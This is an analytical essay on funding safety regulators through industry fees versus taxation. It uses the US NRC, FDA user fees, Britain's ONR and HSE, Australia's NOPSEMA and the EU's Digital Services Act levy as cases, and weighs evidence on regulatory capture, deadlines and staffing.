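The NRC's budget for the 2026 financial year is $971.5 million. The government pays $152.6 million of this because the law excludes it from cost recovery. The excluded costs include overseeing state regulators and some of the help for new reactor designs. After small billing adjustments, the NRC has to collect $818.8 million from the industry, or about 84 per cent of its budget. It expects to collect $188.2 million from service fees, which are mainly hourly charges, and $630.6 million from annual fees.

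The NRC calculates its hourly rate of $337 by dividing $788.9 million of staff and support costs by the 2.34 million hours it expects its staff to spend directly on regulatory work. Only about $154 of the rate pays the people who do that work, and the rest goes on support staff, offices, computers and other overheads.

The rate was $318 a year earlier. It rose mainly because the equivalent of about 121 full-time staff left, many through a government resignation programme. The costs in the calculation fell by 3.3 per cent, but the number of working hours fell by almost 9 per cent, so each hour charged to companies had to cover more of the overheads.

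The country's 95 operating power reactors split $527.6 million equally, or $5.554 million each. Each also pays $325,000 towards regulating spent fuel and closed reactors. If the NRC spent 4,000 hours on one reactor in a year, the owner would owe another $1.35 million, for a total of about $7.2 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour earns that in six days.

The annual fee rose by $235,000 in 2026, partly because the NRC expected to bill fewer hours to individual reactors after its staff found quicker ways to review licence renewals. Unless the regulator's budget also falls, a company that saves money through a faster review will pay some of it back through its annual fee. Congress has limited this effect by capping the annual fee at the 2015 amount adjusted for inflation, or $6.537 million.

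Since 1 October 2026, the NRC has also capped the service fees for each application that ends in a formal safety evaluation. It sets a maximum for each type of application and a lower one for any application that looks simpler. The NRC can raise the cap only for a problem that a diligent applicant could have avoided, that the NRC did not cause, and that will substantially delay the review or increase the work. A company has 45 days to dispute its cap.

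According to the NRC's announcement, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*, applicants will know the maximum fee in advance and can plan their budgets. This helps applicants, but the cap removes part of the case for hourly charges. If a safe design is unusually difficult to review, the NRC cannot charge the applicant for hours beyond the cap. It has also promised not to recover that money from other companies, so taxpayers would probably pay. Some commenters on the plan feared that NRC staff would become reluctant to do work that might exceed the cap. The NRC replied that staff would have a reason to find the most important safety issues early, and that it did not expect to exceed the caps. The caps are too new to tell who is right.

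### The British and Australian systems

Britain's ONR gets well over 90 per cent of its income from the nuclear industry. It mainly charges for its inspectors' time and includes overheads in the bill, so an operator that takes up half of the inspectors' time also pays roughly half the overheads. In America, the annual fee is the same for two reactors even if one needs much more attention. The British method makes a troublesome site more expensive to run, but a good operator also pays more when it proposes improvements that ONR has to review.

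Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, gets most of its funding from levies. An operator starts paying the safety case levy when NOPSEMA accepts its safety case and continues for as long as the facility operates in NOPSEMA's waters. The levy for a platform or vessel has one part for the safety management system and another for the facility. NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Levies Policy* (2025) gives each type of facility a rating, which NOPSEMA multiplies by a fixed amount.

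The current rates took effect in July 2024, after a 13 per cent increase. According to NOPSEMA's *2024–25 Cost Effectiveness Report*, a fixed platform pays A$255,700 for its safety management system, plus A$52,650 for each rating point. A platform with a rating of five would pay A$518,950 a year. Pipelines have lower rates and pay only after a major revision of their safety case.

NOPSEMA cannot raise these levies by itself, because they are legally taxes. It must publish a cost recovery statement that explains its costs and charges. The Department of Finance assesses the risks of the charges before the responsible minister approves the cost recovery statement (Australian Government, 2022). This process gives operators two chances to object before they pay more, but it also means the regulator needs a minister's agreement to increase its income.

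NOPSEMA collected A$61.9 million in levies in 2024–25, or 71 per cent of its income. The government contributed A$21.3 million, most of it a special payment made because NOPSEMA expected its levies to fall short in the long run. NOPSEMA expects levies to provide about 91 per cent of its income in 2025–26 and the government about 4 per cent.

The published accounts also show that NOPSEMA's charges do not match its costs every year. Delayed hiring helped keep its spending to A$53 million in 2024–25, and it had A$12.6 million left over from levies, interest and other charges. It plans to use the surplus gradually, which is reasonable if its income rises and falls with the industry. But its 2025–26 budget shows a deficit of only A$0.7 million, so operators will wait a long time to benefit.

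The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked the figures in this report but gave no opinion on them. Its letter is dated May 2026, more than ten months after the financial year ended. Published accounts like these show operators where their money went, but not whether a more efficient regulator could have done the same work for less.

### Small entrants and shrinking industries

An equal annual fee is hard on small operators. The American fee of $5.554 million comes to about 70 cents per megawatt-hour sold for a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time, and about $14 for a 50-megawatt reactor. The NRC has therefore adopted a separate scale for small reactors, with fees based on their power. None of these reactors is operating yet, so nobody has paid fees under it.

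Review costs come even earlier, before a new company has anything to sell. Since October 2025, companies applying to build advanced reactors have paid a reduced hourly rate for much of the NRC's work, initially $148 and then $154 under the 2026 fee rule. *NRC Finalizes FY 2025 Fee Rule with Significant Break* (2025), an article by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, gives an example of a review that would cost about $9 million at the full rate and just over $4 million at the reduced rate. The reduced rate covers the salaries of the NRC's reactor staff but none of the overheads, and the industry's 2026 bill excluded $19.4 million of those overheads.

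This discount means the companies that create the risk do not pay the full cost of controlling it. The best defence is that the first company with a new kind of reactor pays for the regulator to learn about the technology, and later applicants benefit. But the discount depends on the type of reactor, not on what the company can afford, so a start-up with billions of dollars behind it gets the same rate as a struggling one. Britain has used grants instead. In 2023 the government awarded the American company Holtec £30 million to help get its small reactor design through ONR's assessment. A grant can go to the companies that need it most, and the regulator still receives its full fee, but ministers have to choose which companies to help.

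A levy with few payers can change sharply for reasons that none of them control. Only one private company still pays the NRC's annual fee for uranium recovery. Its fee fell from slightly more than $50,300 in 2024 to $27,700 in 2025, then rose by 82 per cent to $50,300 in 2026. By contrast, about 2,300 users of radioactive materials were paying the NRC when Connecticut took over the regulation of most such users in the state at the end of the 2025 financial year. The number fell to about 2,200, which helped to push up the fees of the rest, but the effect was small because so many remained.

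The NRC reduces these swings by leaving some costs out of the fees for its smallest groups, which again moves those costs to taxpayers. A regulator could also build a reserve, as NOPSEMA has, or make a departing operator pay its share for another year or two. An exit charge would give the regulator time to cut its costs, but a bankrupt company could not pay it. New York's levy on frontier AI developers will have similar swings if only a handful of companies have to pay.

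### Disputes over bills

Operators are more likely to accept a bill if somebody independent can review it. HSE charges companies by the hour when its inspectors find a serious breach of safety law. Its own staff used to have a large part in deciding disputes about these charges, and the cleaning and maintenance company OCS challenged this in court. In 2017 HSE introduced panels chaired by an independent lawyer. But companies that dispute the NRC's fees send a form to the agency's own finance office. This is probably good enough for correcting the number of hours on an invoice, but less suitable for deciding whether the regulator needed to do the work.

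Disputes about levies can threaten much more of a regulator's income, because one mistake in the formula can affect every bill. The European Union faces this problem with its fee on large online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges them for its costs, including those of investigations, databases and deciding which services are large enough to qualify.

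The Commission divides its estimated costs by the number of services and adjusts each share in proportion to the service's users. If the costs were €50 million and there were 25 services, the basic share would be €2 million, and a service with twice the average number of users would owe about €4 million. No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income from the year before (European Commission, 2023), so a company with an annual profit of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million.

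The ceiling protects small companies, but it also means that a huge platform with no profit can pay nothing, however much work it causes. Meta complained that this left profitable companies with an unfair share. The fees are small for companies of this size. europe.pub reports that the Commission charged €58.2 million in total in 2024, and Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected a bill of €11 million for that year.

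Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, for 2023, and the General Court annulled them on 10 September 2025. The Commission had estimated user numbers with data from outside companies and attached its method to the decision it sent to each platform. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the General Court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a type of EU law that the European Parliament or national governments can block.

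The companies did not get their money back, though. The judges had found no mistake in the duty to pay, so they kept the bills in force temporarily while the Commission corrected the procedure, for which it has up to 12 months after the judgments become final. This protected the regulator's income during the dispute, which is important for any regulator funded by fees. The judges also accepted that the Commission could use one counting method for all platforms, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. But *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) points out that the judgments did not settle whether data from outside companies are a fair way to count users.

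The dispute was still going on in August 2026, when *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that other challenges were pending and that the lack of a clear counting method also left smaller services unsure whether they had crossed the threshold of 45 million users. The parties had a little over two months to appeal against the 2025 judgments. If nobody did, the judgments became final in about November 2025, and the Commission has until about November 2026 to replace the annulled bills.

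The Commission could have avoided the procedural defeat by putting the whole formula into law before it sent the first bill. It would also have had less to argue about if it had divided its costs among platforms according to a figure that companies already report and auditors check, such as revenue. Revenue is a worse guide than user numbers to how much supervision a platform needs, since a free service can have many users and earn very little. But a slightly less accurate formula may be worth having if it keeps companies from spending three years disputing how to count users.

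## Whether industry money bends a regulator's decisions

Dividing a regulator's costs fairly among the companies it regulates does not make it independent of them. Some critics of cost recovery want taxpayers to fund safety regulation instead, as they fund the police. The best-studied case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has charged drug companies fees since 1992. Researchers have shown that the deadlines attached to these fees affect when the FDA approves drugs, but they still disagree about whether this has made the drugs less safe.

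### The case for general taxation

A safety regulator works for the people an accident would hurt, but it deals with companies every day and never hears from most of those people. If the companies also pay its salaries, its staff may start to think of them as customers who deserve quick and friendly service. Inspectors hear complaints from companies that fail inspections, but nobody thanks them for the accidents they prevent. Funding the regulator through taxes makes it clearer to everyone that it serves the public.

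A regulator that depends on fees loses money when a company leaves. In much of the European system for approving medicines, a company can choose which country's agency leads the assessment and earns most of the fee. An agency known for tough questions could lose work to a more lenient one. The owner of a nuclear reactor can't move it abroad but can close it, so a regulator that charges only a few operators might hesitate to demand an expensive repair.

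Companies that pay a regulator may expect something in return, such as a say in how quickly it works. Fees can also draw staff towards the work that companies want done. Until 2002 the FDA could spend its drug fees only on reviewing new drugs, so it had much more new money for that work than for checking whether drugs already on sale were harming people.

Supporters of industry funding usually reply that a tax-funded regulator depends on politicians instead. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 57 regulators of energy, communications, transport and water. Ninety per cent had to settle their budgets every year, and for more than a quarter, the government could change an approved budget without the legislature's oversight. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some governments cut the budgets of tax-funded regulators to pay for the pandemic response, although fee income could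 also fall when companies were struggling.

This reply assumes that fees protect a regulator from politicians, but politicians who can replace a regulator's leaders can influence it without controlling its budget. Fees have not reliably protected the FDA. BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* reports that the agency spent two years reversing guidance that companies had received under its previous leaders. Some of its recommendations changed again after its commissioner and another senior official left in spring 2026.

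### Which problems tax funding would remove

Industry funding could affect a decision in several ways, and general taxation would deal with only some of them.

| Possible influence | How it could affect a decision | Would tax funding remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies have a say in the fee | The regulator avoids annoying them before the next increase | Yes, but politicians would control the budget |
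| Income depends on the decision | The regulator earns more by saying yes, or by finding a fault | Yes |
| Companies bargain over targets | The regulator hurries to meet a deadline they wanted | Partly, since companies could still lobby for deadlines |
| Staff hope for jobs in the industry | A reviewer avoids upsetting a future employer | No |
| Staff see companies as customers | Inspectors value good relations over strict enforcement | Probably not |

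The OECD found that 43 per cent of fee-funded regulators set their own fees and another 45 per cent propose them to the government or legislature. Companies have little control over these fees, though a regulator that sets its own may charge too much.

There is good evidence that it can be harmful for a regulator's income to depend on its decisions. The US patent office receives much of its money from fees that inventors pay only after it grants a patent. In *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (2013), Frakes and Wasserman found that after Congress made the office rely almost entirely on fees in the early 1990s, it became relatively more likely to grant patents to large companies, which paid higher fees, and in fields where owners usually paid to renew their patents. Granting a bad patent is not the same as approving a dangerous reactor, but the study shows that officials can respond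 to a financial incentive even when they don't personally receive the money.

Patent examiners also show why tax funding would not be enough. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners were more lenient towards the firms that later hired them. Staff also move from medicines regulators to the industry. Bien and Prasad reported in 2016 that of 26 cancer and blood specialists who left the FDA after reviewing drugs there in the 2000s, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. They did not test whether these reviewers had been lenient, but the temptation to favour a future employer would be the same if taxpayers had paid the reviewers' salaries.

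A regulator can also come to see companies as customers without charging them fees. The FAA gets its money from general taxation and taxes on things like airline tickets, and does not bill Boeing for certifying aircraft. But in 2003 it began a "Customer Service Initiative" for the airlines it inspected. Congress investigated in 2008, after an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying aircraft that had missed mandatory inspections for cracks.

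### The bargain behind American drug fees

Before 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70 per cent of new medicines were first approved outside the United States, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to review 90 per cent of applications by a deadline, originally 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority drugs, meaning those that offer a significant improvement on existing treatments.

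The Chamber, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, reports that the median approval now takes 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs. These medians almost exactly match the current deadlines, counting the two months the FDA takes to accept an application. The fees have clearly helped to speed up reviews, but the figures suggest that many decisions still come close to the deadline.

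A company pays more than $4 million when it submits a new drug with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approves it. It also pays annual fees for approved drugs. The law sets a target for the FDA's total revenue, and the agency adjusts its fees to meet it, so another approval mostly spreads the same total over more fees rather than bringing in extra money. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, was largely right about individual decisions when he told BioSpace that the fee pays for reviewers and a timely review but "does not buy yes".

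The bargaining over targets is more worrying. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies. If the fees lapsed, the agency could lose many of its reviewers. The law firm Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) explains that everyone involved therefore treats the renewal as legislation that "must pass". According to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), the FDA also risks losing tens of millions of dollars if it misses its goals. A late decision hurts the agency immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

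### Are drugs approved near the deadline less safe?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published the best-known criticism of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They reported more safety problems among drugs approved in the two months before a deadline than among drugs approved at other times. The FDA replied that the data contained errors and that its own figures showed no significant link.

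Carpenter admitted omitting four or five severe warnings but said that the FDA had missed others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. In the corrected figures, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a severe warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5 per cent of the other 226. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent.

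These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs. If four of the 13 were counted by mistake, the difference would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

A 2012 paper by Carpenter and colleagues, covering 1,034 drugs, gave stronger evidence about timing. A priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to win approval that month as one still under review in its fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, the chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. For standard drugs, Congress moved the deadline from 12 months to 10 in 1997, and the surge in approvals moved with it, which is hard to explain unless the deadline influenced the timing of approvals.

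Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new severe warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They suspected that reviewers under pressure rushed the final discussions about a drug's label and how to manage its risks. A doctor might then prescribe a useful drug at the wrong dose or to the wrong patient.

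Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so that more of them reach the deadline, but this doesn't seem to explain the results. The comparison group contained drugs approved after the deadline, which should include many of the most difficult ones. Carpenter and colleagues also got similar results when they compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had been under review for about as long before the fees existed.

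The FDA's side was still not convinced. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported in *Time Enough for Safety* that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant after they corrected the data and added other plausible explanations. Neither side was neutral, since Lanthier and Nardinelli had also written the agency's rebuttal in 2008 and Carpenter was defending his own work.

Other researchers followed drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that safety problems were about 1.9 times as frequent after near-deadline approvals. They also found fewer problems with drugs that the FDA had reviewed in less than 200 days, perhaps because the fastest reviews involve easy decisions. This suggests that speed alone is not dangerous, but that having to finish a difficult review by a deadline may be. The link between deadlines and safety problems is plausible, but less certain than their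 effect on when drugs are approved.

### Withdrawals and the wider record

If the fees had made the FDA careless in general, more drugs should have left the market for safety reasons. The US government's audit office found in 2002 that the share of drugs withdrawn had risen only slightly, from 3.1 per cent in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 per cent in the eight years after. In 2005, Ernst Berndt and other economists found no significant increase.

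These studies are good evidence against a large fall in safety, but they can't isolate the effect of the deadlines because the fees also paid for more reviewers. Suppose that 4 per cent of drugs would have needed withdrawal without the fees. Suppose also that the extra staff cut this to 3 per cent for two-thirds of drugs, but decisions hurried by the deadlines raise it to 6 per cent for the rest. The average is still 4 per cent, even though the deadlines cause avoidable harm.

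Slow reviews also lead to deaths. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Such estimates depend heavily on how much good each drug does, and they leave out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. But they are a good reason to fix the problems with the deadlines without going back to 29-month reviews.

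Regulators also rush approvals when no fee depends on the timing. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that almost 19 per cent of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also surged before Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved during these rushes had more reports of serious harm, including deaths. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so the December surge does not look like an attempt to meet an annual target.

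Cohen and colleagues think reviewers hurry simply because they want to finish pending work. Their findings show that replacing fees with taxes would not stop the hurrying, but they don't prove the FDA's fee deadlines harmless, because a formal deadline could add to the pressure of an informal one. Allowing a short extension when a serious question comes up late would deal with the problem more directly.

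### The 2027 renewal

The current fees expire on 30 September 2027. In August 2026, after more than a year of negotiations with companies, the FDA released a proposed agreement for the five years that follow. It held a public meeting in September, took comments until 16 October, and must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The FDA negotiates the agreement with companies but mostly just consults patient groups.

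One proposal would let the FDA extend a deadline once after a factory inspection finds problems and the company responds (Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026)). This is sensible, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who finds a worrying result in the clinical data in the last week before the deadline. The proposals also include financial incentives for companies that run clinical trials in the United States. These incentives are industrial policy, and they show that politicians can use a fee for their own purposes even when companies pay it.

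### Why a funding share proves little

In 2022 the investigative journalist Maryanne Demasi compared medicines regulators for the BMJ. She found that industry fees provided 96 per cent of the Australian regulator's budget, 89 per cent of the European Medicines Agency's, 86 per cent of Britain's, 85 per cent of Japan's, 65 per cent of the FDA's budget for human drugs and about half of Canada's. Critics often cite these figures as evidence of capture.

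The figures show how common industry funding is, but ranking agencies by their dependence on it does not show which are most lenient. The share of an agency's budget that comes from industry depends partly on what the agency does. Fees paid for only about 46 per cent of the FDA's whole budget in the 2024 financial year, because it also regulates food and other products that bring in little fee income. The FDA can therefore look much more or less dependent on industry, depending on which of its activities the figure covers.

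The share also leaves out the terms of payment, such as whether the law fixes the fee or the regulator has to negotiate with companies every five years. By law, American drug fees must supplement money from Congress rather than replace it, but companies can still bargain over deadlines. A better comparison would record who sets the fee, what happens to the regulator's income if it says no, and what the companies get in return. It would then test whether regulators with worse terms make more mistakes on similar drugs.

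### The Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a serious conflict of interest even though it paid its safety inspectors mainly with money from Congress. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated the safety of their rigs. In a typical year it brought in more than $10 billion for the government. Congress let it keep some of the rent on offshore leases, but most of the royalties went elsewhere.

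The government had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. A field producing 100,000 barrels a day at $75 a barrel earned $7.5 million a day, of which the government received about $1.4 million through a royalty of 18.75 per cent. Shutting the field for a month to fix a safety problem would delay more than $40 million of public income. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the presidential commission concluded that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had put the pursuit of revenue ahead of safety.

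Personal relationships with industry made things worse. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff at a Minerals Management Service office in Louisiana had accepted gifts from companies, including trips to sports events. One inspector had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. Funding the agency from general taxation would not have prevented the gifts or the conflict of interest.

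The government split MMS into separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety by October 2011. Britain had done something similar after Piper Alpha. Separation removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the safety agency still answers to a government that wants the royalties. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence*, by two OECD staff, warns that pressure grows when several events coincide, such as an election, a jump in the oil price and the arrival of a new agency head. It adds that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent in practice than one in a separate body. A regulator's formal place in government is therefore a poor guide to its independence, as is the share of its funding that comes from industry.

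### Paying a regulator to find faults

Fees can also make a regulator too strict. Since October 2012, Britain's HSE has charged companies for its inspectors' time when they find a "material breach", a violation serious enough to put in writing. The charge, called fee for intervention, began at £124 an hour. If a visit and the letters that followed took five hours, HSE charged the company £620, but only if inspectors had found a material breach.

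Inspectors earn no commission, but HSE keeps income from the scheme, so managers could reward inspectors who find more breaches. HSE might now bill a company for a minor problem that once led to friendly advice. Companies might also become less willing to ask an inspector for help. Martin Temple, an industrialist who reviewed HSE for the government in 2014, thought the scheme damaged its reputation for impartiality. He recommended phasing it out unless HSE could break the link with its funding or show that the benefits outweighed the damage.

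Later that year, an independent panel led by Professor Alan Harding of Liverpool University found no evidence that the fee had influenced HSE's enforcement policy. The panel thought the scheme had moved costs from taxpayers to companies that broke the law, and saw no better alternative. Its conclusion is reassuring about official policy, but a slight change in how inspectors judge borderline cases would be difficult to detect.

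A researcher could look for an effect of HSE's Fee for Intervention by comparing its inspectors with those of local councils, who enforce the same safety law in most shops, offices and warehouses but cannot charge the fee. The comparison would cover how often each group found breaches before and after the fee began in October 2012. A sudden rise only at HSE would suggest that the fee mattered, especially if most of the extra breaches were minor. The researcher would need to allow for HSE's decision at about the same time to concentrate on more dangerous workplaces, where its inspectors should find more breaches anyway.

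### How fees affect the need for inspections

*Regulatory Finance in Alternative Models of Regulation* criticizes economists' theories of regulation for mostly leaving out the cost of the regulator. Marette's model includes this cost and provides a different argument for funding the regulator partly from taxes. A fee leaves a company with less profit to lose if the regulator catches it cheating, so the regulator may have to inspect more often.

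If the number of companies is fixed, the necessary chance of inspection in the model is

**chance of inspection = cost of a safe plant ÷ (profit before safety costs − fee).**

Suppose each of ten companies earns £10 million before safety costs and must spend £2 million to make its plant safe. If taxpayers fund the inspections, the regulator must inspect 20 per cent of the companies, because 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. If the companies fund them instead and each inspection costs £8 million, every company must pay a fee of £2 million. The required chance of inspection then rises to 2 ÷ (10 − 2), or 25 per cent. If an inspection costs only £1 million, the chance rises to 20.4 per cent, so the choice between fees and taxes hardly matters.

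Taxes also have a hidden cost, because they can discourage work and investment. If each inspection costs £8 million, taxpayers would spend £16 million on an average of two inspections, while fees would have to raise £20 million for an average of two and a half. If each pound of tax costs the economy £1.25, both methods cost £20 million. Charging each company a £1 million fee and covering the rest with taxes would be slightly cheaper, at about £19.7 million.

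In Marette's model, fees alone are best when inspections are cheap and taxes are costly to raise, and taxes alone are best when the reverse is true. If inspections cost too much, no regulation is best. These results depend on perfect inspections, identical companies, and penalties that can take a cheater's whole remaining profit. Marette mentions the risk of collusion between companies and inspectors but expects penalties to deter it. Because the model assumes that the regulator tries to do what is best for society, it cannot show whether fees cause capture.

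### Separating the money from the deadline

The evidence from the FDA can't show whether industry funding affects a regulator's decisions, because the fees, deadlines and extra staff were introduced together. A useful natural experiment would change who pays but keep the deadlines and total budget the same. France came close in 1999, when the government began using a tax on companies with high-risk plants to reduce labour taxes. The tax had previously funded only the inspections of those plants. The companies kept paying it, but the general budget now funded the inspectors.

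A researcher could check whether French inspectors then issued more orders or took more companies to court over similar violations. The best period to study is short, because the AZF chemical factory in Toulouse exploded in September 2001 and the government soon hired 250 more inspectors. A finding of no change would be weak evidence about the FDA, because the French companies had paid a tax fixed by law and had not negotiated deadlines in return.

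The American renewal would allow a better test, because the separate fee programmes for new drugs, medical devices, generic drugs and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) all expire on the same day in 2027. Congress could replace the device fees with a guaranteed five-year grant of the same size, keep the deadlines and staff, and leave the other three programmes alone. Outside experts would then re-examine a random sample of device decisions from before and after the change, without knowing which period each came from, and do the same for a programme that had kept its fees.

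Devices would suit the test better than new drugs because the FDA makes far more decisions about them. As in the proposed trial of acceptance, detecting a fall in serious errors from 10 to 5 per cent would take about 430 decisions in each group, and more once the comparison programme is included. The FDA clears about 3,000 routine devices a year but approves only about 50 new drugs, so 860 drug decisions would take 17 years. If errors fell only in the device programme, industry money had probably been causing some of them. If they did not fall, Congress could run a second test, keeping the fees but setting the deadlines without negotiating them with the companies.

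## Whether regulators get enough money and skilled staff

A regulator with no ties to industry still can't judge a safety case if it can't afford engineers or can't find any to hire. Fees can provide the money, but a government can stop the regulator from spending them, dismiss its leaders, or keep its salaries so low that specialists work elsewhere.

### What regulators report about their own resources

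The OECD survey has the broadest data on regulators' money and staff, with answers from 31 countries in early 2021. According to OECD's *Financial resources*, half of the 57 regulators relied entirely on fees, 28 per cent relied entirely on the national budget and 22 per cent used both. Most fees were periodic charges based on a company's revenue or activity. Four in five fee-funded regulators set their fees to recover costs, and most revised them every year.

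Cost recovery may help regulators keep their fee income. The OECD's *Equipping agile and autonomous regulators* reports that governments could use the fees for other purposes at 28 per cent of regulators with a cost-recovery principle and 75 per cent of those without one. But the second group had only about eight regulators.

Forty-one per cent of regulators with mixed funding said they had had too little money to do all their duties over the previous five years, a much higher share than among regulators with a single source of funding. That is only about five regulators, and in some cases the shortage may have led to the mixed funding. Peru's transport regulator normally relies on fees, but the OECD counted it as mixed because the government gave it emergency money during the pandemic.

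Hiring was a more common problem than money. Most regulators of every funding type said they had enough money, but 21 per cent couldn't recruit enough people overall and another 51 per cent had trouble filling certain jobs, often in data and IT. Nearly three-quarters had to follow government pay scales, and these regulators tended to pay less competitively than the companies they regulated. More than a quarter needed approval, usually from a ministry, before hiring anyone.

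The regulators assessed their own resources, and few public bodies will say they have too much money. The survey shows only correlations, and the OECD did not measure whether better-resourced regulators made better decisions. The survey covered economic regulators, which mostly set prices and license companies. Safety regulators probably have more trouble hiring, because an economist can move from telephone regulation to water regulation more easily than a reactor physicist can move to regulating chlorine plants.

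Later figures show little progress on independence. *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* (Van Langen, Prieto La Noire and colleagues, 2025) analyses the latest OECD survey, which covered 149 regulators in 42 countries. The average score for regulators' legal protections, on a scale from 0 to 6, rose only from 4.11 in 2018 to 4.14 in 2023. Independent panels helped to choose the leaders of 46 per cent of regulators. But scores like these describe formal arrangements, which a government may be able to override.

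### Political control of the American nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers most of its budget from industry, but it can't spend that money without an appropriation from Congress. If Congress approves a smaller budget, the NRC charges companies less and employs fewer people. The fees therefore do more to reduce the expense to taxpayers than to protect the agency's budget.

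On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut staff and reorganise in consultation with a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, though some functions, such as licensing new reactors, were allowed to grow (Federal Register, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). The NRC had to propose a wholesale revision of its regulations within nine months and finish it within 18. The order gave the agency at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one could keep operating. It also reduced the staff and functions of the NRC's independent committee of reactor safety experts to the legal minimum, and required the agency to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

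The order said that the NRC charged applicants by the hour, with long reviews "that maximize fees". This incentive is weaker than the order suggests, because Congress sets the NRC's budget. Billing more hours mostly reduces what the agency collects through annual fees and gives it no more to spend, though a long review could help managers argue for a larger budget the next year. The order's stronger argument was that only two reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, although weak demand and very high construction costs had also stopped many projects.

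An agency that has to cut staff, meet deadlines and rewrite its rules at the same time is less free to spend another three months on a difficult safety question. The order did not decide any particular application, though, and Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 to regulate efficiently. An elected government is also entitled to decide how much risk the country should accept in return for more electricity.

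In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Hanson said he was fired without cause and contrary to law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* notes that he was the first commissioner fired since the NRC began in 1975. His term was due to run until 2029, and the law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

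A year later the Supreme Court made that protection very doubtful. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that courts had at first applied broadly to boards like this. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the judges left room for an exception only where an agency exercises no executive power. The NRC issues and enforces licences, so it would be hard to fit into that exception. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that presidents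 can now remove the heads of most independent agencies at will, although the central bank kept its independence. Critics immediately named the NRC as a possible target, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026).

### Fewer staff and faster reviews

The NRC has also lost many experienced people. *Nuclear Power* (September 2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the NRC lost a net 500 or so staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Even before the executive order, GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) reported that the NRC struggled to hire and keep the people it needed to license advanced reactors.

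Congress had tried to help with the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law that gave the NRC powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. The GAO found that over the next two years the agency gave 18 people performance bonuses totalling $335,000 but did not use its new hiring or pay powers. Officials said they first had to finish a reorganisation and a tool for predicting which staff they would need. The tool is late, and the NRC now expects it by the end of 2026.

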